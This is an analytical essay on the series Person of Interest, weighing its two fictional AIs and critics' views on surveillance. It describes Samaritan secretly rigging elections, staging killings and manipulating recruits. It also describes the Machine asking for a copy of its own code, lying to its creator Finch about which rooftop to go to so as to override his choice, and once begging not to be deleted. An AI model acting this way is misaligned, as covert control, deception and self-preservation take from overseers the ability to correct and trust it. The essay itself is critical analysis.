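Samaritan's gentlest recruiting method is an online treasure hunt. Claire Mahoney, a gifted student who once beat three chess computers at the same time, becomes obsessed with it after both her parents die in a road accident. The hunt leads her to hack a private military contractor called Silverpool, whose men come after her. They corner her on a rooftop at the last clue, and a hidden sniper kills them. She then finds a phone with a message from Samaritan offering protection, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Claire Mahoney*.

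Samaritan runs a recruitment game every 27 days, each time in a different city. The puzzle gives a lonely, talented person something to live for. Claire chooses to play, but she is already working for Samaritan without having chosen to, because the documents she stole expose Silverpool's crimes and remove a potential competitor. The game also led her into the danger that Samaritan rescued her from.

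In "Honor Among Thieves", a nonprofit plans to give every student in New York a tablet, using $12 million from a governor Samaritan put in office. The free tablets would help many families, but Finch and Root believe they run Samaritan's software, which would let it watch the children and influence what they learn. Parents wouldn't know this was happening, so they couldn't complain to the school as they could about a textbook they disliked.

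Adults get similar treatment through VAL, a voice-activated search engine that Samaritan plans to use to steer people's decisions. VAL's makers were already using it to exploit depressed customers. The A.V. Club's review of the *Person of Interest* episode "Q & A" observes that Samaritan doesn't need to invent futuristic brainwashing because humans already have. People use a search engine to avoid comparing every option themselves, so they may not notice when it leaves one out.

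PopMatters notes that Samaritan also buys and sells newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists. Newspapers often change owners and dismiss staff, so nothing looks wrong. Readers lose the chance to decide whether they should be alarmed, although the best defence of the practice would be that it prevents alarm.

Voters lose more, because they still go to the polls but no longer choose who governs them. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* describes how Samaritan rigs the election for governor of New York, installs a puppet by assassination, and has done the same 57 more times around the country. Greer could defend this by arguing that a governor who obeys Samaritan will make better decisions than one who obeys donors.

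In Maple, a small town in upstate New York, Samaritan reorganizes the entire local government to hide a factory that makes brain implants. Reese and Root go there to look for Shaw and conclude that Samaritan is also using the town to study how people behave. Residents who ask too many questions lose their jobs. PopMatters suggests that most of the people Samaritan interferes with carry on as before, perhaps a little happier. The people of Maple may well like living in an orderly town, but they never agreed to be studied.

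Samaritan's killings are often disguised. In "The Cold War", Reese is trying to stop a woman named Rachel Farrow from killing her abusive husband. Greer's deputy, Jeremy Lambert, reaches her first and tells her that her husband has died of an accidental insulin overdose. In fact, Lambert had poisoned him. Rachel is free of her husband and hasn't become a murderer, which is arguably better than anything Reese could have arranged. But the husband gets no trial, and Rachel loses the chance to change her mind.

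Samaritan can also make somebody else do the killing. To get rid of Simon Powell, it finds a mentally unstable stranger and arranges for the stranger to lose his job. The stranger breaks down and goes on a killing spree in which Powell seems to be a random victim. Samaritan causes this murder using the same kind of prediction that the Machine makes to help people prevent murders.

In the "Correction" at the end of the fourth season, Samaritan kills people it considers aberrant or disloyal. One is Dominic, a gang leader and murderer, and New York is probably safer without him. Another is Devon Grice, a government agent who had helped Control look for Said's laptop. Samaritan saw both men as causes of disorder, and a guardian that acts against disorder in general has no reason to treat a critic differently from a criminal.

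### The case Greer and Claire make

Greer has reasons for wanting a ruler who isn't human. He lived through the Blitz as a child and later joined MI6, the British intelligence service. In 1973, MI6 sends him to kill a Soviet agent, Oleg Luski, who shoots Greer's colleague during the chase. Luski reveals that he works for MI6 too, and that Greer's superior, Blackwood, is a Soviet double agent. Greer kills Blackwood and burns his own file. By then he believes that the "invisible lines" between countries will soon disappear, along with wars between nations, according to a speech recorded in Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*.

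Forty years later, Greer tells Finch that he wants to live under a more just rule, in which Samaritan decides by logic and nobody can bribe it or turn it into a double agent. TV Obsessive points out that although Greer didn't choose the name Samaritan, it fits how he and his followers see themselves, as the heroes of the story.

Claire's version is more appealing. In "Q & A" she takes Finch to a charter school and shows him Samaritan's efforts to improve education and reduce shortages of food and water. She thinks it is trying to save people, not subjugate them. As PopMatters summarises her argument, she also accepts that this means taking away free will and causing some collateral damage. Her parents died in a senseless accident, so a planned world must be very attractive to her.

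The series supplies a stronger argument than either of them makes. In "The Cold War", Samaritan eliminates crime in New York for a day. Finch says there is one murder in the city every 18 hours, or about 487 a year, while his group handles 23 cases in the first season. Even if the group handles several times as many off screen, Samaritan could save far more people by repeating that day all year. Parents whose child was saved this way might reasonably not care that nobody had voted for Samaritan.

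But Samaritan arranges the peaceful day to get the Machine's attention. When the Machine still refuses to meet, Samaritan leaks the names of people in witness protection and thwarts the group's rescues, according to TVLine. It could have kept preventing murders, but it let people die to get a conversation. Greer might argue that permanent peace justifies one bad day. Even so, New Yorkers would be safe only as long as their safety suited Samaritan. Its record on the peaceful day also looks better than it should, because a poisoning that passes for an accident isn't counted as a crime.

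Claire had defended collateral damage without seeming to realise that it might include her, and Finch answers by pointing to her own injury. She had come to him with a gunshot wound, pretending to be on the run from Samaritan, and he had removed the bullet. He asks how far Samaritan will go to make the children at the school believe in it, if it was willing to shoot her to get what it wanted. The shots were supposed to miss. When Claire later tells Greer that she could have died, he reminds her that it would have been for a good cause, according to the Person of Interest Wiki.

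### The two AIs in a classroom

The Machine finally agrees to meet Samaritan at an elementary school in New Rochelle, just outside New York. Root speaks for the Machine. Samaritan speaks through Gabriel Hayward, a ten-year-old who taught himself programming and hacked the Department of Defense, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Gabriel Hayward*.

Samaritan says that people have fought wars over their religious beliefs for thousands of years and will destroy themselves without structure. According to Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest*, it regards free will as an excuse for ideology, which leads to killing. It says that from now on people will need to believe only in Samaritan, because it is "a god."

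The history is partly right, since people have long killed each other over beliefs. But Samaritan's remedy is another belief, in which Samaritan is the god and kills many of those who resist. There could be fewer wars if everyone gave in, but the same could happen if any other creed won.

The Machine replies that the world belongs to human beings and that they should keep their free will. The two AIs disagree about who should be in charge, not about the question philosophers usually ask about free will, which is whether people's choices are really their own if earlier events cause them. Both AIs can predict people extremely well, and the Machine doesn't conclude from this that people's choices aren't their own.

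The Machine's reply is an incomplete answer to the crime-free day. A murder victim loses every choice she would have made later, so anybody who values free will should want fewer murders, and Samaritan can prevent more of them. The Machine would have done better to separate preventing murders from the rest of Samaritan's programme. Stopping a killer takes away a choice he had no right to make, while rigging an election takes a choice away from millions of people who weren't hurting anyone. New Yorkers could consistently want Samaritan to stop murders and refuse to let it rig elections, but Samaritan doesn't offer them that option.

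Guidance also doesn't have to mean control. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking, and the patient can ignore her. Samaritan could publish its plans for schools and water supplies, let experts look for mistakes and leave governments free to say no. None of the benefits Claire lists depends on secrecy. People would probably shut Samaritan down if they knew about it, which explains why it hides but gives them no reason to want it hidden.

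The Machine also claims to have a "moral code" that Samaritan lacks. Samaritan says it has seen that code waver, and that it learned on waking that the Machine had tried to kill it. Samaritan presumably means the case of Roger McCourt, the congressman whose number the Machine sent when his death might have kept Samaritan from going online. This is Samaritan's best point, and the Machine has no good answer. But the Machine refuses to be called a god, as Root has called it for years, because it has learned that there is little difference between gods and monsters.

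Samaritan says it won't wipe out humanity, but the reason it gives is self-interested, since both AIs need the information people generate.

Samaritan asks the Machine whether it knows it can't win, and the Machine says yes. Samaritan then asks if it will give its life to save its human agents. The Machine answers that they share its belief in free will and are willing to die for it. Finch and Root might agree, but Detective Fusco, who risks his life at the stock exchange in the next episode, still doesn't know the Machine exists.

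Meanwhile, the Machine's allies apply the same principle to Shaw. Samaritan knows her face, so they keep her handcuffed in their hideout, an abandoned subway station, according to Doux Reviews' write-up of the *Person of Interest* episode. They are right about the danger, because Samaritan's people capture her soon after she gets out. But unlike the people of Maple under Samaritan, Shaw knows who is holding her and why, and she can tell them what she thinks of it.

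### What they have in common

Finch trusts the Machine less than it trusts itself. In "The Cold War", he tells Shaw that even their supposedly benevolent AI asked them to kill a congressman, and that it's a short step from there to killing many people for the good of the majority. According to Gizmodo, Shaw reminds him that she used to kill people based on the Machine's information, and that he built it for that purpose.

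Both AIs secretly watch everyone without permission, and both use people who don't know what they are working for. Said wrote code for an anonymous company, and the typists at Thornhill restored the Machine's memory without knowing what they were typing. Both AIs also recruit people in trouble. Samaritan found Claire when she was grieving, and the Machine began reforming Root while she was in a psychiatric hospital. The A.V. Club's review of the *Person of Interest* episode "Q & A" compares the two women's fanaticism.

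The human teams also resemble each other. The Person of Interest Wiki pairs Finch with Greer, Reese with Lambert, Shaw with Martine and Root with Gabriel. In "The Cold War", Lambert turns up his collar and talks to a street camera just as Reese does. In Hong Kong, Finch befriends Elizabeth Bridges, who owns a small technology company, and pays a thief to mug them both so he can put software on her laptop.

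The case of Simon Lee, the pollster who noticed the rigged election, is worse. Finch and Shaw save his life by producing false data that convinces him his forecast was wrong, and Samaritan loses interest in him. But Lee was right, and he was the one expert who might have exposed the fraud to the public. The deception takes away his confidence in his own judgement and helps Samaritan keep the fraud secret.

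The five questions from the start bring out the differences more clearly than the AIs' own speeches do.

| Question | The Machine | Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| What harms may it act on? | Terrorism and planned killings, though McCourt was planning neither | Threats to the country or to itself, and anything it considers disorder |
| How much does it reveal, and to whom? | Usually a number, to Finch's group or officials; far more to Root | At first, whatever Greer asks for; later, what it chooses |
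| Who carries out its decisions? | Finch's small group and, until 2014, government agents | Thousands of operatives, plus police and officials who may not know whom they serve |
| Who can object? | Finch and his friends, who can also refuse | Nobody it has to listen to |
| Who can stop it? | Finch at first; hardly anyone after he frees it | No public authority; Finch eventually uses a virus |

On the last question, the Machine and Samaritan are uncomfortably close, because by the fourth season the public can't stop either of them. They differ more in the row about objections, which Finch tests himself by refusing both AIs. When he won't kill McCourt, the Machine doesn't send anyone else to do it, and Finch walks away from the team unharmed. When he asks Claire at the charter school what will happen if he won't join Samaritan, four armed agents step out.

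## Whether to free, destroy or restore the Machine

In "YHWH", the fourth-season finale, Samaritan tries to destroy the Machine by turning off the electricity. The Machine runs in boxes across the national power grid, so each blackout shuts down part of it. The Machine rings a payphone on the far side of a wall, and Root breaks through with a sledgehammer to answer it.

The Machine needs Finch and Root to carry it out. It first sends them for a compression algorithm and memory chips, which they get from a former number who recognises Finch. It then sends them to an electrical substation in Brooklyn, where they copy the Machine's core code into a briefcase while Samaritan's men attack. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan compared the contents of the briefcase to "a strand of DNA" that the team would have to grow back into the Machine.

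In *Person of Interest*, Finch isn't sure he wants to save the Machine. A gang leader is holding Reese hostage, and Finch at first refuses to sacrifice him for an AI that is "borderline homicidal" on its worst days. The Machine knows about his doubts. As it fails, it apologises and says it "had to invent new rules". According to a review of the episode on Doux Reviews, it adds, "If you think I have lost my way, maybe I should die". It also promises that it won't suffer. Finch answers that he created it and can't let it die.

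Finch could end the Machine here by doing nothing, and it has given him permission. He refuses for a father's reasons and doesn't mention the millions of people it watches, who also have an interest in the decision. The Machine's permission doesn't prove that it has good character, since an AI that knew Finch well would expect him to refuse. But in 2006 it begged him not to delete its memory, and now it at least treats the decision as his.

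### Growing the Machine back

Finch unpacks the code onto 300 linked PlayStation 3 consoles, which Reese cools with liquid nitrogen. Nolan had told TVLine that one question for the new season was whether it would be the same Machine when they turned it back on.

The restored Machine malfunctions at first. In "SNAFU", the episode with the 30 mistaken numbers, Finch and Root ask it to look into their pasts so that it can learn to judge context. Instead, it classifies them as threats and locks them out. It can no longer tell past from present, so it keeps reliving the 42 times Finch killed an earlier version. It sends an amateur assassin after Reese, and Root has herself anaesthetised so that it can't attack her through the implant in her ear.

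The Machine's conclusion is understandable if it has only the records to go on, since Root and Reese have killed many people and Finch did destroy its earlier versions. He has to reason with it, because shutting it down again would confirm its fears. What the team saved in the briefcase is enough to restore the Machine's abilities, but it can't trust these people until it knows which events are over.

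### Ten billion defeats

The restored Machine is still weaker than Samaritan, so in "ShotSeeker" Finch looks for a way it could win. He builds a miniature Samaritan from malware that the real one has been spreading, and tests it against a miniature Machine. Both run on laptops inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks signals, so neither can get out. The miniature Machine loses every one of more than 10 billion fights.

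Root wants Finch to rewrite the Machine's code. According to TVmaze's *ShotSeeker Recap*, she suggests only a more defensive stance, but he won't make the Machine dangerous. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 505*, he refuses because he doesn't want to encourage aggression in such a powerful AI, and because he thinks the Machine, being far smarter than he is, should change its own code.

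The second reason is hard to reconcile with the first. Finch rejects a small change that he could choose and inspect, but leaves the Machine free to make any change it likes. He may think an AI that has to decide for itself whether to fight will be more careful than one told to fight by its maker. Still, he spent years keeping other people from changing its code, and here he gives up his own control over it too.

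The Machine's 10 billion straight losses are also weaker evidence than they appear, because every contest uses the same miniature Samaritan. If Finch made a mistake when he built it, every contest repeats that mistake. The losses would put the Machine's chance of winning below about one in three billion only if each contest were an independent trial. The cage also leaves out whatever the real Machine could do with outside help.

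The losses also don't show that Finch's restraint on the Machine causes them. To find out, he would have to put a third program in the cage, a miniature Machine without the restraint, and see whether it did better. The earlier versions give him reason to fear building one, even on a laptop. But without that comparison, neither he nor Root knows how much safety the team would have to give up, or whether giving it up would help.

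Relaxing one of the Machine's limits helps in "Reassortment". The rebuilt Machine is an open system, so Root can use it to find a cure when Samaritan releases an engineered flu in a hospital. The cure saves Fusco and two hospital workers. Samaritan still achieves its aim, because the authorities order everyone vaccinated, which will let it collect the whole population's DNA and decide who may live.

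### Finch lets go, and a second team appears

In "The Day the World Went Away", Samaritan identifies Finch after he visits the café where he had his first date with Grace. Root tells him she has given the Machine a way to defend itself, which will work only if he activates it. Soon afterwards, Jeff Blackwell, the former convict the team had dismissed as harmless in "SNAFU", shoots Root as she drives Finch away from Samaritan's operatives. She dies in hospital, and the police arrest Finch for treason.

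Finch tells Samaritan through a camera in the interrogation room that he will abandon his principles and kill it. A payphone rings, and the Machine speaks to him in Root's voice. He asks whether it can get him out. "You created me; I can do anything you want me to," it says, as quoted in TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on Finch’s New Mindset, Root’s Evolution*. The Machine cuts the power and frees him along with every other prisoner in the building.

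In a casino in 2003, Finch told the Machine that it existed to help people, not him, but now it releases a jail full of strangers to help him escape. The Machine had also sent the team Finch's number, apparently because Samaritan wanted him dead. After the escape, Reese realises that it was warning them about what Finch might do. The Machine helps its maker even though it treats him as a possible perpetrator, like anyone else on the list.

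While Finch drives to Texas to steal a weapon, the Machine sends Reese, Shaw and Fusco to Washington to protect the president from people who want to end his surveillance programme. Samaritan has done nothing to stop the attack, which persuades Shaw that it no longer considers even the president relevant. Three former numbers turn up to help: the technology billionaire Logan Pierce, Joey Durban and Harper Rose. The Machine has formed them into a second team and had sent them Reese's number.

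The A.V. Club welcomes the second team because it was always odd that the Machine seemed to respond only to murders in New York, and because people it has rescued know what they are fighting for. But a second team also weakens one of the few checks on the Machine. Finch's refusal to kill Congressman McCourt ended the matter, whereas a Machine with another team can ask somebody else, and the first team might never find out.

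### Ice-9

Ice-9 is a computer virus that the military keeps at an air base in San Antonio. It can destroy Samaritan, but it will also destroy the Machine and damage much of the world's computing. Nolan called it the "nuclear" option in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* (2016). He thought the world could recover from the economic damage, and said Finch had not used such a virus sooner because it would destroy the Machine.

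Finch needs a module belonging to a hacker named Barnett to make Ice-9 spread. He breaks into Barnett's house and threatens to tell the FBI that Barnett sold the module to the Russians. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan*, the Machine supplied the information. Finch had originally built the Machine as a closed system so that nobody could use its knowledge of people's secrets against them. By ".exe", the second-to-last episode, he is doing this himself for a reason he considers good enough, and other users would presumably have had such reasons too.

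Finch carries the virus, Ice-9, into NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, where copper mesh in the walls cuts him off from the Machine. He uploads it, but it won't start until someone speaks a password, and Samaritan's men catch him first. Greer shows him the good that Samaritan has done and says Samaritan wants the Machine as a companion. Finch replies that they can never know whether Samaritan cares about human lives, so he will never give it control. Greer also warns that another superintelligent AI will arise eventually. Finch has no answer to that, and Ice-9 wouldn't solve the problem, because it would destroy both AIs without preventing anyone from building another.

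Greer has been trying to find out whether the Machine knows the password. He reasons that Finch, who won't cede control, would never have trusted it with the password, so Finch's death will save Samaritan. Samaritan seals both men in a room and removes the air. Greer dies, but Finch survives because the Machine flashes the door code on his phone, using a modem that Reese and Shaw have connected. The NSA had kept the modem as evidence against Edward Snowden.

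Greer was wrong about the password. When Finch hesitates at the controls, the Machine tells him that the password has eight letters and that the decision is his. He realises that the Machine has known the word, "Dashwood", all along. It could have imitated his voice and released the virus itself. He says the word, and the virus starts to destroy both AIs.

This is about as much respect as the Machine ever shows for a person's choice. But the billions of people who depend on the computers that Ice-9 will damage get no choice.

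### The world without the Machine

Throughout the episode, the Machine helps Finch decide by showing him what would have happened if he had never built it. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest knows there's only one answer to "what if?"* compares this to *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a suicidal man the world without him so that he will want to live. In this episode, the Machine shows Finch the world without it, and wants him to go ahead even though it will die. TVmaze's *exe Recap* describes each scene.

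| Person | Life without the Machine |
|---|---|
| Finch | Uninjured and rich, with Ingram still alive, but he never meets Grace |
| Carter | Alive, and a lieutenant |
| Fusco | A private investigator who drinks, disliked for informing on corrupt colleagues |
| Shaw | Still kills for the government, including Henry Peck, the analyst who asked questions |
| Reese | Saves Jessica from her husband, but she turns him away and he kills himself |
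| Root | Works for Greer and agrees to kill Senator Garrison |

After most of these, Finch says that the world without the Machine would be different, not better or worse. That seems fair, since Ingram and Carter, who are dead in the real world, are alive in this one, but Reese and Peck are dead. The Machine then shows him the scene with Root, in which Samaritan exists anyway and nobody opposes it. An earlier scene hints at this, since every kind of case except missing persons has become less common at Fusco's old precinct.

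Part of the forecast has independent support. Claypool said that the government cancelled Samaritan because it learned that the Machine worked, so without the Machine it might well have kept funding Samaritan. It is less clear how Greer would have got control of it. In the real history he stole Claypool's backup drives, but without a cancellation the NSA would have owned Samaritan, and he would have needed another way to get it. A government Samaritan might have been terrible too, but that future would have been different from the one the Machine shows.

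Finch can't check the Machine's forecasts, and he has hardly any time to think about them. TV Guide complained that they flash past while he is creeping through the NSA, so he can't digest them. He relies on the Machine's excellent record of predicting murders a few days ahead. Forecasting ten years of a world that never existed is much harder, and no event will ever show that the forecast was wrong.

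The Machine is arguing for its own destruction, which makes it more credible, since people usually believe testimony that harms the witness. In the next episode, however, Shaw reveals that the Machine has asked for a copy of its core code, which slightly weakens this reason to trust it.

Even a perfect forecast would show only whether Finch's Machine was better than no Machine, not whether he had to keep it secret or whether a court could have overseen it. Samaritan can also make forecasts. In the finale, it fills the screens in Times Square with images of people tearing each other apart and tells Finch that it can save them. If predicting a disaster were enough to justify a guardian, it would justify Samaritan too. Finch needs another reason to prefer the Machine, and he has one because the two AIs differ in how they treat people who refuse them.

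### "return 0"

The Ice-9 virus crashes the world's banking system and sets off looting. The A.V. Club's *The moment that truly matters is Person Of Interest’s last episode* notes that the scenes around the team look much calmer than the reported near-collapse. Samaritan has an offline copy of itself in a vault at the Federal Reserve. Finch and Reese get in by pretending to have a nuclear bomb, and Finch infects the copy, but one compressed version escapes to a Russian satellite, where it can wait until the virus has passed.

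Only a copy of the Machine can follow Samaritan, and somebody has to send that copy from a rooftop antenna that Samaritan is about to hit with a cruise missile. Finch objects that the Machine never beat Samaritan in the simulations. The Machine replies that it doesn't have the option of losing, according to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*. The reply shows determination but doesn't explain why the Machine should win this time. The copy wins anyway, perhaps because compression weakened Samaritan or because the miniatures simulated in the cage were never good models of the real AIs.

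Finch locks Reese in the vault and goes to die in his place, but the Machine directs Finch to the wrong roof. Reese is on the right one with the real briefcase, because he and the Machine had agreed to save Finch. Nolan says in TV Insider's *The ‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Series Finale’s Farewells* that they made this agreement "relatively early on." Reese finishes the upload, and Samaritan's agents shoot him just before the missile hits.

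Reese chose this, so the Machine hasn't sacrificed him in the sense that Finch forbade over the chessboard. But Finch had also made a choice, and the Machine lies to him about the building to replace his decision with one that it and Reese prefer. Finch is alive and free to return to Grace as a result, and most viewers will be glad, but the Machine, the better of the two AIs, has still controlled the person it loves most.

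As it shuts down, the Machine admits to "many mistakes" and asks Finch whether they helped some people. He says they did.

### What goes back in the bottle

A week later, the authorities have contained the virus. The government blames China for the attack and says the missile was an accident. When a committee's chairwoman raises Northern Lights, Garrison tells her the programme has shut down and its staff have new jobs. Then the servers in the team's abandoned subway station come back on. The copy has returned from the satellite, and it plays a recording in which the old Machine explains who it was. Nolan compared this to an amnesiac finding notes, and the Thornhill printouts had worked in a similar way. A payphone rings near Shaw. She answers it and smiles up at a camera.

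Nussbaum, in PopMatters, finds this ending "more than a little pat". She acknowledges that the new Machine has the same power and directives as the old one, but thinks the finale is meant to "put the genie back in the bottle" when a world that has changed this much can't change back. Her view is supported by how quickly people apparently return to living as they did before, within a week of two superintelligent AIs fighting over the planet, one of which had been choosing governors.

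The same events support a nearly opposite reading, in which only the public's ignorance is restored. The Machine is again watching everyone in secret, without their consent. Nolan told TVLine that "the mission keeps going", and Plageman added that the Machine might have operatives around the world. To TV Insider, Nolan described someone in the city "listening out to whispers", with the Machine guiding and helping people. He meant this as hope, and it is for someone about to be killed, but everyone else is under surveillance they don't know about.

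The second reading fits the plot better. Nussbaum is right about the mood, though, because the finale treats the ringing phone purely as good news. In some ways the public is worse protected than in the first season. Finch, who argued with the Machine and refused it when he thought it was wrong, has left to be with Grace. The Machine calls Shaw instead. She has just tracked down and shot Blackwell for killing Root, though she agreed with him that her friends wouldn't have wanted her to. The chairwoman might have held hearings or cut off the money, but Garrison has told her that the programme no longer exists.

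## Whether Person of Interest criticises surveillance or makes it acceptable

Most people who watch *Person of Interest* to the end will be glad when the payphone rings, even though the call means the surveillance is back. Academic critics have mostly been uneasy about this kind of reaction. They acknowledge the show's corrupt officials and murderous AI, but think it does more to make surveillance acceptable than to criticise it. Other critics, including a researcher at a civil liberties group, saw the series as a warning about surveillance.

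A critic can watch the episodes closely and judge whether they favour surveillance, but finding out whether they change anyone's mind takes evidence about viewers.

### Precaution and helplessness

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez use the work of the sociologist Frank Furedi as the basis for what they believed was the first substantial academic article on the series. In Furedi's account, after the attacks of 2001 people stopped asking how likely a disaster was and started preparing for whatever was possible. If another attack is inevitable, there seems to be no time to gather evidence or hold trials, and somebody has to act at once. This precautionary culture, as Furedi calls it, also encourages people to see themselves as vulnerable and therefore dependent on a protector.

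The two scholars find both attitudes in the series. A number means that something bad is already coming, and Finch says that "only the paranoid survive". In the first-season episode "Root Cause", a man who lost his job to budget cuts is framed as a killer, and even his wife suspects he may be a terrorist. Most of the people Reese rescues are terrified and thankful. A few, such as the mob boss Carl Elias, can look after themselves, but the rest need heroes with a great deal of money, military training and access to the Machine.

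Finch's group also never turns to politics. Its members distrust the government, but none of them campaigns against it or considers moving to a more open country. When the analyst Henry Peck works out that the Machine exists, Reese concludes that "There's no one to tell". The one protest movement, Vigilance, turns out to be a tool of the company it opposes.

The charge of precaution fits the government in the series better than it fits Finch. Furedi objects to acting on bare possibilities, but Reese has to find out what is happening before he acts, because he learns so little from a number. Shaw's old job, shooting people on the word of "Research", is much closer to what Furedi objects to, and the series treats it as a scandal. But the Machine is almost always right, so in the story it really is only a matter of time before something terrible happens to the person of the week, whereas viewers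 who assumed this about the people they met would nearly always be wrong.

The charge of helplessness is harder to answer. Resistance sometimes works. Detective Carter breaks up a ring of corrupt police officers, though one of them later kills her, and the leak about Northern Lights leads a senator to order the programme shut down. In the fifth season, which the article doesn't cover, three people whom the team once rescued return to rescue others, but they do so as the Machine's operatives and have no more say over whom it watches than before.

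Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez find only "timid hints" of criticism in the series. That seems too weak a description of a story in which the government blows up a ferry to silence one man. The series harshly criticises the people who run surveillance, but is much less critical of the technology, which almost always does what its makers hoped.

### A detector that works and a threat that is real

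Grondin and Hogue (2023) mainly object to that gentleness in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*. They argue that the series adds to the hype about big data as a cure for everything and makes surveillance seem banal. They think it could have supported a full analysis of the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but fails because it accepts uncritically that AI can detect security risks. Their subtitle still calls it "a cautionary tale", which is compatible with this criticism because a story can warn about who might get hold of a surveillance system while assuming that the system works.

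A first-season flashback to 2005 both criticises surveillance and makes it seem acceptable. Ingram, selling the Machine to intelligence officials, tells them he would rather have a machine watching him than "somebody like you". He also argues that if a machine spies on everybody, it technically violates nobody's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Gizmodo found the pitch "evil and awesome". In the next room, the Machine labels one of the officials a threat, and Finch whispers that he knows.

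The scene satirises the officials well, but it also supports Ingram's sales pitch. Viewers have just heard that a machine is a safer watcher than a man like this one when they see the Machine detect what is wrong with him. They would have learned something different if the Machine had labelled the wrong man, as a real detector of rare crimes usually would.

Abigail Nussbaum, writing for PopMatters, finds a similar gap in the series' treatment of terrorism. It leaves out the question of whether the United States needed the Machine in the first place. Its premise is that without the Machine, more attacks on American soil would have followed those of 11 September, and she thinks this "fatally undermines" its questioning of the surveillance state. At the trial that Vigilance stages, for instance, Finch says that 54 attacks were prevented, and viewers never learn otherwise, so the Machine's opponents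 have to argue that privacy is worth more than 4,000 lives.

In the real debate of 2013, people could reasonably doubt that the NSA's surveillance programmes prevented much. *Real Spies, Fake Spies, NSA, and More* (Zegart, 2013) concluded that the NSA had shown the programmes to be legal but had not shown them to be valuable. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, noted that officials kept returning to a couple of cases, such as a failed plot to bomb the New York subway. *Person of Interest* has no character who could reasonably raise the same doubt about the Machine.

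Nussbaum's "never" is a little strong, because the series does cast doubt on particular claims about terrorists. The prosecutor is wrong about Peter Collier's brother, and Greer stages an atrocity. A viewer could learn from Greer's plot to ask who gains from a threat. But in these cases people are responsible for the mistake or the fraud, and the attacks that the Machine detected remain real.

### The Machine in Root's voice

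MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* makes a different objection, about how the show makes viewers feel towards surveillance. The article revises its writer's earlier view that the show's picture of inescapable surveillance was "anything but sanguine", because of the fifth season. It praises the start of that season, when Samaritan has the upper hand, glitches break up the opening titles, and the labels on the heroes switch from assets to threats, so that viewers see a familiar world differently. Later episodes, it argues, win back viewers' trust in automated security by making the Machine female and sentimental. The Machine takes Root's voice and appearance for the last two episodes, recalls its moral education, and teaches its agents that sacrifice is noble.

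MediaCommons describes the same pattern in *Homeland* and *Zero Dark Thirty*, citing the scholar Rebecca Adelman, who argues that such stories use women in security work to draw pathos from the job's emotional burden. Viewers who watch a female agent weep feel sad with her, but they feel bad only "around" what she did, not about it, and the practice continues.

The Machine's farewell fits this description closely. It admits to mistakes without naming any, and the only person who answers is Finch, who loves it, rather than anyone whose home Reese searched for no good reason.

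Root's voice can't explain all of this. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez note that Root was already calling the Machine "she", and even "Mom", in the third season. By then viewers had also seen it hire an office full of typists to save its own memories. Nor is a human voice enough to make an AI lovable, since Samaritan speaks through a ten-year-old boy and is more frightening as a result. The Machine is lovable mostly because it cares about the main characters. It has no such relationship with the millions of other people it watches, but they don't appear in the scenes that make viewers cry.

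### What Nolan says the series is for

Nolan wouldn't dispute much of Nussbaum's description. Two weeks after the premiere, in The Huffington Post's *'Person Of Interest' Creator Jonathan Nolan On Why We Should Be Paranoid* (2011), he said that the show takes the surveillance state "for granted and asks the next question", which is what someone can do with the information. He had reason to make that assumption. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, he traces the idea to his childhood in 1970s Britain, where the authorities backed security cameras everywhere because of the Irish Republican Army's bombings. The United States didn't yet have those cameras when he moved there in the late 1980s.

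It is legitimate to set one question aside in order to ask another. A philosopher who asks whether it is right to torture a man to find a bomb will usually stipulate that the man knows where it is. This does no harm as long as everybody remembers that real interrogators seldom know this. Nolan was careful about this in Smithsonian magazine, where he called the Machine's grasp of motives the fictional part. But people who only watch the episodes don't get that reminder, and so much else in the story had turned out to be accurate after Edward Snowden's disclosures that they might easily believe a machine could grasp motives too.

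He admits that the series assumes such a device could be good "in the right hands", which raises the same difficulty. Viewers know that Finch is the right person to control it because they have watched him for five seasons, at home and in flashbacks, but no citizen will ever know that much about the person running a secret system.

By the fourth season, the showrunners were also asking how the information might be used on the people it describes. Nolan promised Gizmodo "the connective tissue between Samaritan and the West Wing". Greg Plageman said it was fascinating to imagine a more intelligent being altering human behaviour according to its own idea of what would be better for us, as people have altered the behaviour of animals. This worry concerns control rather than privacy, and the academic critics give it too little credit. Samaritan's election rigging would be wrong even if all its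 predictions came true, so the series' assumption that AI works does little to weaken its criticism of control.

### Critics who took it as a warning

The critics disagree partly because the series changed. The A.V. Club's *How Person Of Interest captures the national post-post-9/11 mood* says the premiere's point seemed to be that the surveillance state "wasn't invasive enough", and that few reviewers had noticed how far the tone had since shifted. This is a fair description of the premiere, in which Finch complains that the government knows about ordinary murders and does nothing, and his remedy is to use more of what the Machine collects.

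In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Dave Maass called the show "the best possible kind of homework". Maass was a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online privacy, and he thought the series succeeded in bringing the group's daily work to a popular audience. But he was glad to see the end of the "silly" story about privacy terrorists, evidently because it showed defenders of privacy with guns and hostages.

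Soave, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, finds countless examples in the series of why it is foolish to let government sacrifice liberty for security. That lesson is certainly there, but it doesn't apply to Finch, a private citizen. A viewer could therefore accept it completely and still be happy for a well-meaning billionaire to watch everyone.

David Grondin has written on both sides. In *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment*, Grondin (2014) says that entertainment about the national security state can always serve as an advertisement for it or a critique of it. He notes that the series almost anticipated PRISM, and treats the show's dystopia as a possible basis for criticising a state that violates its citizens' privacy. The article he wrote with Hogue nine years later is much harsher. This doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, since the earlier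 essay is about governments that overreach, which the series handles well, and the later one is about whether algorithms can find dangerous people, which it handles poorly.

### Nolan and the series in the age of real AI

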